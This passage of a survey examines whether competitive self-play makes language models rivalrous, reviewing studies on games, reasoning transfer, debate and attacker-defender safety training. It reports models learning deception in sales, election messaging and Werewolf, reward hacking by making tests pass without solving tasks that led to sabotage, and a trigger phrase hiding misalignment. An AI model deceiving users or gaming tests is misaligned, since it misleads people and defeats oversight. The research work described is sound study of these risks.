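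Some earlier results are easy to classify this way. Hanabi partners always receive the same score, so the drop from 24 points to 2.5 must come from miscoordination. The greedy language models that Piche and colleagues trained on Trust-and-Split show conflict, because they took coins from copies they understood. Training on joint rewards solved the problem.

In Sisask and colleagues' driving simulation, one network drove every car, but each car's penalty for a collision varied at random between 0 and a maximum. In about 19% of random pairs, at least one car has a penalty below a tenth of the maximum, but such pairs accounted for 49% of the collisions. Because the cars shared the same conventions, this shows the effect of payoffs. Cars with low penalties crashed more because collisions reduced their reward less, which put them in conflict with other road users over how much risk to take. This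 isn't evidence of spite, since the reward gave them nothing for damaging another car.

Cornelisse and colleagues' results are harder to classify. Collisions fell after training with half an hour of human data, as one would expect if the policy had lacked human conventions. But the penalty changed what training rewarded as well as what the policy knew. The retrained policy may have collided less because it picked up human drivers' caution, since it waited for others where the original squeezed through a gap. A cleaner test would keep the weights and rewards fixed and either let the policy watch its partner for a while or have the partner signal what it was about to do.

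Changing the scoring has a similar complication, because most policies would need retraining on the joint score, and the result would be a different policy from the one that failed. But Gigaflow's policy takes its reward weights as an input, so a researcher can change some of its priorities without retraining it. A researcher can also give a language model new instructions.

The causes would be hardest to separate in Diplomacy. DORA may have misread the other players' moves, or those players may have understood each other well enough to gain at its expense. With seven players, both can happen in the same turn.

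## What has competitive self-play changed in language models?

Language models that train against copies of themselves get better at the games they play and, in several studies, at mathematics and science questions. Whether they also become more rivalrous is largely unknown, because researchers mostly tested reasoning.

### How a language model plays itself

A language model can play both sides of a game because each prompt specifies which player it is. Kuhn poker, for example, uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first prompt gives the model the rules, its role as player 0, its card (the jack) and the legal moves. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move in a fixed format. A program picks out the move, updates the game and gives the same weights a new prompt for player 1, who holds a different card.

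If player 1 bets, player 0 can fold and lose its one chip, or call by adding a second. Both of the other cards beat player 0's jack, so calling would certainly lose two chips, and folding is right even though it loses the round.

In most of these studies, the reward comes only at the end of the game, usually +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then makes the winner's responses and reasoning more likely and the loser's less likely, with a separate update for each seat. A sensible fold in poker can therefore become less likely because the player had bad cards, and it takes many games to distinguish good reasoning from luck.

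### One bargaining game under three rewards

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied how competitive a game was by changing only its reward. In the game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists don't add up exactly to the items available, both get nothing.

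If the first player's items are worth X to it and the second player's are worth Y to the second, the first player's reward is

X + λY

With λ = 0, each player is rewarded for its own score. With λ = 1, both receive the joint score. With λ = −1, each receives its lead over the other, which makes the game zero-sum because one player's lead is the other's deficit.

GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each round of training. Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned it to imitate the dialogues in which its seat had scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also recruited 60 people to play against the models, paying them by the point. These are the average scores before training and at their best afterwards:

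| Reward | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With a person, before | With a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Joint score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The highest possible averages between copies were 7.5 and 15. The gains with people matter more because they show that the copies had not just developed a private code, as some earlier models trained by self-play had.

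Much of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with its copy in 6.8% of games, and it often failed because it invented items or forgot its own values. After training on its own score, it reached one in 96.4%. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that it had learned better negotiating tactics. The own-score reward also made the dialogues shorter and less diverse, with a smaller vocabulary. Under the joint reward, they grew longer and the vocabulary did not shrink much.

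Strictly competitive training worked badly. Copies playing each other always average a score of zero under this reward, so the researchers tested each version in 100 games against GPT-4. The models got better at reaching deals with their copies but did no better against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests they routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

The reward discourages agreement because a player who would come out behind does better by blocking the deal, which leaves both players with a score of zero. A failed negotiation could therefore result from good play or from incompetence, and it isn't evidence that the model had developed a preference for the other player to lose.

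### From three games to mathematics

A year later, researchers were using competition to teach models to reason about subjects outside the games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average benchmark scores.

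| Model | Before training | After imitating winning games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the higher average score for all five models. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, so most of the model's gain did not depend on combining the games.

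To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems call for it. These figures are consistent with the model having learned ways of reasoning from the games, but they are correlations. The researchers did not test whether removing one of these habits made the model worse at mathematics.

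### Separate baselines for the two seats

SPIRAL's training was unstable without separate baselines for the two seats. Each baseline is a running average of one seat's results in one game. Each new result moves the baseline 5% of the way towards that result, and training uses the result minus the baseline.

Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe has been averaging +0.4 and the second −0.4. Subtracting each player's average as a baseline makes a win count as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second, and a draw as −0.4 for the first and +0.4 for the second. This removes much of the noise from the update without changing it on average, because the baseline doesn't depend on the moves.

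Without separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning between 100 and 200 steps into training. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, sometimes just the word "bet" in the required box, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy updates.

### Copies compared with fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also replaced the copy with opponents that did not learn. Training collapsed against an opponent that made random moves. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, raised benchmark scores at first, but less than self-play did. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50.9% and 52.3%.

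Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses. But a model that was simply getting better at the games would also beat Gemini more often, so the smaller benchmark gains are better evidence for their view.

### How much of the gain comes from competing

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2 and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning tasks, gained 1.4. Base models have had little or no training in following instructions, so part of their gain may come from learning to reason at length and put an answer in the right format, which other kinds of training also teach.

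*GameSmith* (October 2026) makes it possible to separate the effect of playing from the effect of reading good play. One language model invents new games and another writes the code for them, but neither can change the part that assigns rewards, so every game is zero-sum. A third model writes its own version of each game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions behave differently. The accepted games and variants of SPIRAL's three games make up 336 variants in 29 families.

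A small model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, a process called distillation. It then trained by its own self-play. These are average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | After distillation | After its own self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
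| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, 17 of the 19.4 points came from distillation and the other 2.4 from the model's games against its copy. The teacher's written reasoning was essential, as the student's score fell to 28.8 when it saw only the teacher's moves. The games mattered less, since the same teacher's answers to ordinary reasoning problems raised the score to 60.8, and SPIRAL's three games alone raised it to 60.6.

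With hundreds of variants, the model meets each one only a few times, so a running average for each is unreliable. *GameSmith* therefore plays each sampled variant five times in a row and sets the baseline for each game halfway between the average of the other four results and a prediction based on similar games elsewhere in the collection. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, before a further adjustment that depends on the position. With SPIRAL's baselines instead, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 62.5 to 62.7 and slightly lowered the scores of the Mistral and GLM models.

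These results suggest that competing against a copy only modestly improves a model that already reasons well, at least among models with up to about 12 billion weights. They don't contradict SPIRAL's larger gains, because a distilled model has less left to learn.

### Habits that belong to the game

A reward for winning is the same whether a model uses a general method or a habit that works only in one game. A model playing poker might fold because it has the lowest card and a bet usually means strength, or because it has listed the possible cases and compared their expected values. Both lead to the same move and the same reward, but only the second method is useful in mathematics.

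*Stratagem*, from April 2026, tries to reward the second method more. GPT-4 reads the reasoning from a sample of games and gives it a score φ between 0 and 1 for how general it is, and a score ψ between −1 and 1 for whether it develops from turn to turn. If A is SPIRAL's measure of how much better than its baseline the player did, training uses

φA + 0.2ψ

If a win is worth 0.6 and ψ is zero, a win with fully general reasoning still counts as 0.6, while one based entirely on game-specific knowledge counts as 0.

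*Stratagem* reran SPIRAL from its published code and compared it with the paper's own method on Qwen3-4B-Base. SPIRAL raised the model's scores on seven of nine benchmarks, but the score stayed at 10% on AIME 2024 and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC 2023, both sets of competition math problems. *Stratagem*'s method reached 20% on AIME and 60% on AMC. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between 10% and 20% is three problems.

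Five people also rated samples of the reasoning for abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each sample. They gave the untrained model 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and *Stratagem* 4.06. By this measure, rewarding only wins had already made the reasoning more general.

General reasoning can be unfriendly, since "leave the other player worse off" is also a general rule. GPT-4 scored how the model reasoned and did not assess its goals.

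### Competitive training and cooperative tasks

If competing made models worse partners, the effect might show up in games where the players share a score. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a tiny version of the cooperative card game with a maximum score of 4. Some models trained on one game, one on the two competitive games, and one on all three.

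The researchers also used the models in two systems where several instances of a model answer questions together. In MAD, the instances argue for opposing answers before a judge, and in AutoGen they collaborate. The table gives each model's Mini Hanabi score when playing with a copy of itself and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training games | Mini Hanabi | MAD (arguing) | AutoGen (collaborating) |
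|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.02 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.80 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 0.98 | 75.2 | 80.3 |
| Mini Hanabi | 2.22 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 2.17 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Training on either competitive game alone made the model much better at Hanabi, which it had never played, but training on both left it slightly worse than no game training. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of cooperative training. That doesn't explain why each game helped on its own.

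Part of the answer may be that Hanabi scores depend on more than coordination. A response in the wrong format ends the game with no points, and one that runs too long can do the same. Another tic-tac-toe model, trained without a penalty for long responses, lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games by running over the limit, compared with 9.6% for the original, and its average score was about 1.5 instead of 2.02. A competitive game can teach a model to answer briefly and in the right format, which helps in other games too.

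In AutoGen, the model trained on all three games beat the one trained only on the two competitive games by 1.8 points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are necessary for this kind of task. The evidence is weak, because more than half of the gap comes from AIME, where the two models differ by two problems, and the model trained only on Kuhn poker scored the same as the one trained only on Hanabi. Every competitively trained model did better in AutoGen than the original model, so these results don't suggest that competitive training made the models worse at working together.

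Yuan and colleagues also classified the system's errors on a set of science questions in MAD. After training on all three games, failures such as ignoring another participant's input or drifting off the task fell by 11.5 percentage points. The model did change how it deals with others, but the training included Hanabi, a cooperative game, so we can't credit competition for the change.

None of this measures willingness to cooperate, because neither Hanabi nor AutoGen gives a rivalrous model any way to gain at its partner's expense.

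### Honesty and hostility

Two of the tests could be mistaken for measures of honesty. One is Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. Liu and colleagues found that self-play on their three games raised a model's win rate in Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6% to 84.0%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model won 75.5% with no game training. A high win rate shows skill at misleading an opponent or seeing through one, but not whether the model would mislead someone who had asked it for help.

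The other is Web of Lies, one of the benchmarks in *GameSmith*, which consists of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. A dishonest model could solve them as well as an honest one.

The published results from these reasoning studies include no test of hostility. For example, the models never had to choose between a higher score for themselves and a larger lead over someone else in a task unlike the training games. The greedy play that Piche and colleagues found in social dilemmas remains the clearest change self-play has made in how language models treat others, and it appeared in the games the models had trained on.

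The prompts tell models to win, which is another reason not to read much into competitive behaviour during training. *Stratagem* tells the model that it is playing a two-player zero-sum game and should make valid moves to win. Yuan and colleagues ask for decisions "to win" in the competitive games and "to achieve the highest score" in Hanabi. A model that learns to beat its copy after such an instruction may have learned to follow it well. It may also have learned to compete without being asked, but only a test without the instruction could show this.

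*GameSmith* would be a particularly useful subject for such a test. It found that distillation from more families of games improved reasoning, raising the average score from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. All of those games were zero-sum, so rivalry could be among the general rules a model learns from such variety.

### Conflict between copies as a safety method

Some researchers set copies against each other to make AI systems safer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question that a human judge couldn't settle alone. The judge picks the winner, and the copies receive opposite rewards, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims.

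The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a long contract allows early termination. The judge doesn't have to read the whole contract, because the opponent can point to the clause that forbids it. Using copies helps because they should be about equally good at arguing, whereas a much more skilful debater might win with a false answer.

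Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels. Two debaters took turns choosing those pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% with the debate and 59.4% without it. The debaters chose pixels by searching ahead, so the experiment did not test what training does to a language model.

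In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael used self-play to train language models to argue about passages that the judge, another language model, couldn't read in full. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's answers became more accurate. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not have this effect.

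The result concerns the judge's accuracy and doesn't show that the debaters became honest. One copy has to defend the wrong answer, and training rewards it whenever it convinces the judge. If the method works, the other copy's objections keep the judge from being misled. A debater that later works without an opponent no longer has that check.

Other researchers use the same kind of contest to make models refuse harmful requests. Mickel Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model as both an attacker, which tries to provoke an unsafe answer, and a defender, which tries to answer safely. A separate model judges the result. Both roles improve together, whereas developers more often collect attacks on a finished model and then train it to resist them, by which time attackers may have found new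 ones.

The defender trained through self-play was more robust on safety benchmarks than one trained against a fixed attacker, and the attacker found more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. The defender also refused fewer harmless requests when each role could plan privately before writing.

The researchers prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of this game would answer every attack safely. But training isn't guaranteed to reach one, as KataGo's defeats in Go showed, so a new attacker may still find weaknesses that the model's own copy missed. Because the two roles share weights, the finished defender has also trained as an attacker. The safety benchmarks measure how it handles harmful requests from users, not how it would treat another agent whose interests conflicted with its own.

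## Do models trained to compete behave competitively elsewhere?

A language model that learns to beat its copy at poker might also treat a customer or a colleague as an opponent, or it might compete only at poker. An experiment to test this is easy to describe, but nobody seems to have published a full version as of late 2026. In the closest studies, researchers trained models to win at something and then checked how honest or cooperative the models were.

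### What a transfer test needs

Suppose researchers train a model on zero-sum games against its copies, then freeze its weights and give it tasks with new rules, new partners and no mention of winning. In these tasks, the model can give up some of its own points to lower another player's score. If it does so in 14% of cases, compared with 6% before training, the games may have made it more competitive. But a long training run also changes a model in other ways that could explain the increase. The model may misread instructions more often, or it may have lost some of the considerate behavior its developer trained into it.

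The researchers therefore need a control, a second model that trains equally long on the same games without the rivalry. Liao and colleagues' bargaining game would suit this purpose, because changing one number in its reward turns a strictly competitive game into one where both players earn the joint score. If R is the rate of rivalrous choices, the effect of competing is

(R_competitive − R_before) − (R_control − R_before) = R_competitive − R_control

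Suppose a model makes competitive choices 6% of the time before self-play and 14% afterward. A control model that starts with the same weights but trains without competing has the same starting rate, so researchers can compare the two final rates directly. If the control ends at 11%, competing accounts for only 3 points of the 8-point increase. With 1,000 choices from each model, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 1.5 points, so the researchers could barely tell it from chance. They would need more choices, and several training runs with different random seeds.

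Rewarding the control for the joint score may make it more generous than it was, which could account for a gap between it and the model trained to compete. A third model, trained on puzzles with no other player, would help show which of the two had changed.

The tests also have to differ enough from the training. Facing a new opponent in the same game differs least, playing a new game of the same type differs more, and doing ordinary work for a user differs most. Finally, rivalry has to leave the model worse off, as it does in the choice between options A, B and C. Otherwise, self-interest would explain the result equally well.

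### From one matrix game to others

Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues made an early attempt to answer part of this question in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several rewards. One was the model's own payoff, a "utilitarian" reward counted both players' payoffs, and a "deontological" reward penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. The researchers then tested the models on other matrix games, which are games fully described by a small table of payoffs, and found that some of the moral strategies carried over.

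Comparing rewards this way is a good design because the selfish and moral models otherwise receive similar training. But *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test scenarios are too similar to prove that the model has generalised. A model that had merely learned to prefer one of two options would probably keep preferring it in another game with the same layout.

A selfish reward also differs from a rivalrous one. The stag hunt, another matrix game, can distinguish the two, unlike the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who takes a hare earns 3 whatever the other does. A selfish player hunts the stag if the other is more than 75% likely to join in. A player who wants the largest lead always takes the hare, because hunting the stag can never put it ahead, while taking the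 hare puts it 3 points ahead of a stag hunter and level with another hare hunter.

If a model trained on its own payoff chose the hare in a stag hunt, even with a partner who reliably hunted stags, self-interest could not explain its choice. The model might still be picking the uncooperative option out of habit. To rule that out, researchers would have to vary the wording and order of the options.

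### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on text that won over a simulated audience. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers did the same with campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

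Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained this way, and GPT-4o then checked their messages about new products, candidates and stories. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, trained on winners | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, before | Llama, trained on winners | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
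| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Misrepresentation by the Qwen model rose by 57% in relative terms, but only by about five misleading pitches per thousand. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, an increase of about 31 posts per thousand, while the Llama model's fell by 11 to 23 per thousand.

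The paper's abstract also pairs figures from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the Llama model trained only on winners, while the deception figure comes from the Llama model that also learned from comments. For elections, the gain in votes comes from the Llama model, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from the Qwen model.

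It is harder to tell whether competition caused these changes. El and Zou compare the trained models with the untrained ones, which can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of learning to persuade. A copywriter who never faced a competitor might also learn that exaggeration sells. A suitable control would be a model trained for equally long on pitches that customers had rated one at a time, on a fixed scale.

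Neither explanation easily accounts for the Qwen sales model's results. After training on winners, the model beat its untrained version in only 50.08% of contests, so it had learned almost nothing about winning, yet its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half.

The competition was also unusual. Both pitches advertised the same product, and the model wrote each from the product description alone, without reacting to the other. It could not use one pitch to damage the other, so there was no room for the spite that Macé and colleagues expect when agents compete for rank. The training resembles choosing the better of two drafts, and it raises more concern about dishonesty than about rivalry. It also did not test whether behavior carries over to very different tasks, since the models did the same job on new material.

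In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid against each other for the same contract. Each had a private profile of its actual abilities, and in some versions each could question the other's claims. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions before bidding again.

Ying and colleagues report that the agents drifted towards deception, and that deceptive strategies carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than honest ones did. But the agents learned through new instructions while the models' weights stayed fixed, so deleting those instructions would restore the original agent. The six models also deceived heavily from the start. When they made single bids without permission to deceive, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, which left little room for a rise. The researchers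 compared agents that they steered towards honesty, towards deception or in neither direction, but all of them were competing for contracts.

### Learning to deceive in hidden-role games

Some games reward deception directly. In Werewolf, most players are villagers and a few are secretly werewolves. Everyone talks, then votes on whom to eliminate, so the werewolves do well when the villagers suspect one another.

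Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to play the Minion in a short version of the game. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The model picked a player who was not the werewolf, and its reward increased with how many of the others voted for that player.

Between the first and last 20 steps of training, the share of votes that went to the chosen player rose by a reported 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. The other players were fixed models, not copies that learned alongside the Minion. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their methods generalised using a policy that played the honest side, which won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models. This test measured skill with unfamiliar models, not whether a trained Minion would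 mislead people outside the game. The paper is also unfinished in places, and describes one curve from another task as a placeholder.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked outside the game in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, the closest published work to a transfer test. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning players in three hidden-role games, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wins and penalized moves the game couldn't parse. In the main run, the learning model held one seat, frozen copies of its starting version played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team. The learning model's win rate rose from 57% to 81% after 180 steps.

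They also tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide something from the user, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Another model played the user and judged the answers. An answer counted as a partial lie if it concealed the truth or was evasive about it.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
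| Before any training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games made outright falsehoods less common in the conversations and partial lies more common. There was a similar shift within the games. When the model had a hidden role, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while the share that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%. According to He and colleagues, the record of the game can refute a false statement of fact but not a suspicion. The model seems to have learned in the games to prefer deception that is hard to disprove, and to have carried that preference into the conversations.

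The trained model did not become more deceptive overall. It was less than fully truthful in 73.8% of conversations before reinforcement learning and 76.1% afterwards, a difference that is not statistically significant. It was somewhat more honest than the original model, which was less than fully truthful in 84.5% of conversations.

Rivalry may have had little to do with the change. In one of the training games, Undercover, all players must describe a secret word without naming it, so even honest players learn to hold things back. A model could learn evasiveness from this without seeing anyone as an opponent. The trained model also took no action on about 4% of its turns in the conversations, compared with 0.1% before reinforcement learning, and it couldn't state a falsehood on those turns. A control trained on a cooperative game with secrets would help separate these explanations, but the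 comparison here is with earlier stages of the same model.

These figures also come from the run with a single learning seat, in which the model's partners were copies of itself. In another run, He and colleagues used self-play, with one policy controlling both teams. After 40 steps, that policy won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, a model it had not played before. Its training collapsed near step 90, and its answers ran on until they reached the length limit.

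The skills the main model learned were fairly specific. In a tournament of 17 games, its rating rose because it did better at hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games and simple matrix games did not change significantly. When it had a hidden role, it got much better at beating Gemma but no better at beating a model it hadn't trained against, winning 37.5% of games against that model both before and after training.

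### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The strongest reason to expect rivalry to spread comes from research on other kinds of training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved harmfully in response to prompts unrelated to code, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

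*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on bad advice about several subjects also made it broadly misaligned. Training it on good advice about the same subjects did not, a control that the studies of competition lack. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Models that learn to cheat in training can also misbehave in other settings. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in separate evaluations, though training had never rewarded either behavior.

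Cheating on tests can lead to sabotage, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that beating opponents can lead to rivalry. Secretly putting security flaws in a client's program betrays the client, so it fits a hostile character much better than a friendly one, while playing chess to win fits almost any character. By this reasoning, a game that rewards betraying a trusting partner is more likely than chess to change a model's conduct elsewhere. The training in which Piche and colleagues' model learned to lie about the rules to a frozen opponent would be a better place to look for such a change than poker.

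Researchers could also look for carryover in a model's internal activity. The same survey describes experiments by Soligo and colleagues, who compared the internal activity of a misaligned model with that of the original and extracted a single pattern from the difference. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Removing it from models trained on other harmful data, such as bad medical advice, cut their misalignment by 78% to 90%. Researchers could apply the same method to a model trained on competitive games and its control. If adding the resulting pattern made an untrained model accept a lower score to keep someone else behind, the training would have taught the model something broader than how to play the games.

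A broad effect may not last, since self-play would normally be only one stage of a model's training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Ordinary safety training was less effective for MacDiarmid and colleagues. Their model behaved well in conversations that resembled the safety training but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

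### Why rivalry might stay in the game

A model might learn to compete only in situations it recognises as games. People can likewise be ruthless when they play cards but generous otherwise, because they know when they are playing.

Some evidence for this comes from Betley and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with the user asking for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues got a similar result by telling their model during training that cheating on the tasks was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the sabotage and other misbehaviour did not follow. In both cases, the behaviour that spread seems to have depended on what the action implied about the model, and the request or permission made the action innocent.

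Competitive self-play usually gives this kind of permission, because prompts like those in *Stratagem* tell the model to win. By analogy, that should help keep the model from competing outside the game. But the evidence concerns bad code and cheating, so researchers would have to test this on games directly. They could train one model with the usual instruction to win and another on the same payoffs presented as ordinary business, with no mention of a game or winning, and then compare how each behaves elsewhere.

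*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment rather than remove it, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. Betley and colleagues had created such a trigger on purpose by training a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase was present. The model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase appeared.

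Anything that looks like a contest could trigger rivalry. A model that was considerate in conversation might put winning above everything else when a task had a score, a counterparty and a deadline, as auctions and price negotiations do. A test that used only friendly conversations would miss this, so transfer tests should also include real work that resembles a game.

### Differences among released models

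Released models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Competitiveness scores varied much less, from 0.28 to 0.38.

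The developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or reasoning ability did, but cooperation rates changed between older and newer models from the same developer. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso writes that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would face 33 times as much defection, but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. If every move that isn't cooperation counts as defection, defection would nearly double, from about 50% to 94%.

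Models also differed in how they ended a ten-round game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth.

These rates are poor evidence about rivalry. Suppose a player faces tit-for-tat in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Always defecting wins 14 to 9, and cooperating until a final defection wins 32 to 27. Both strategies win by 5 points, so a player who cared only about its lead would be indifferent between them. A model that cooperates for nine rounds could be as intent on beating its opponent as one that never cooperates, and a model that never cooperates might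 just reason badly about its own interests.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), where models played centipede games. In these games, two players take turns either to stop the game or to pass the decision to the other. Behaviour varied more between models than between versions of the game or the prompt. GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative and always passed in one of the two versions. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model in Affonso's comparison, is from the same developer and numbered generation, so the developer is at best a rough guide to how cooperative a model will be.

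None of these differences can be traced to self-play. Affonso uses the term for a test in which a finished model plays against itself, not for a training method. Successive models differ in size, data, instructions and many stages of training, and a change in any of these could alter how often they cooperate. To isolate the effect of self-play, a developer would have to train two versions of one model that differed only in whether their training included it.

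The results of the Concordia contest can't be traced to self-play either. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 25 teams submitted agents for social situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, so no difference between the entries could come from training. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which could give the agent a memory or do its arithmetic.

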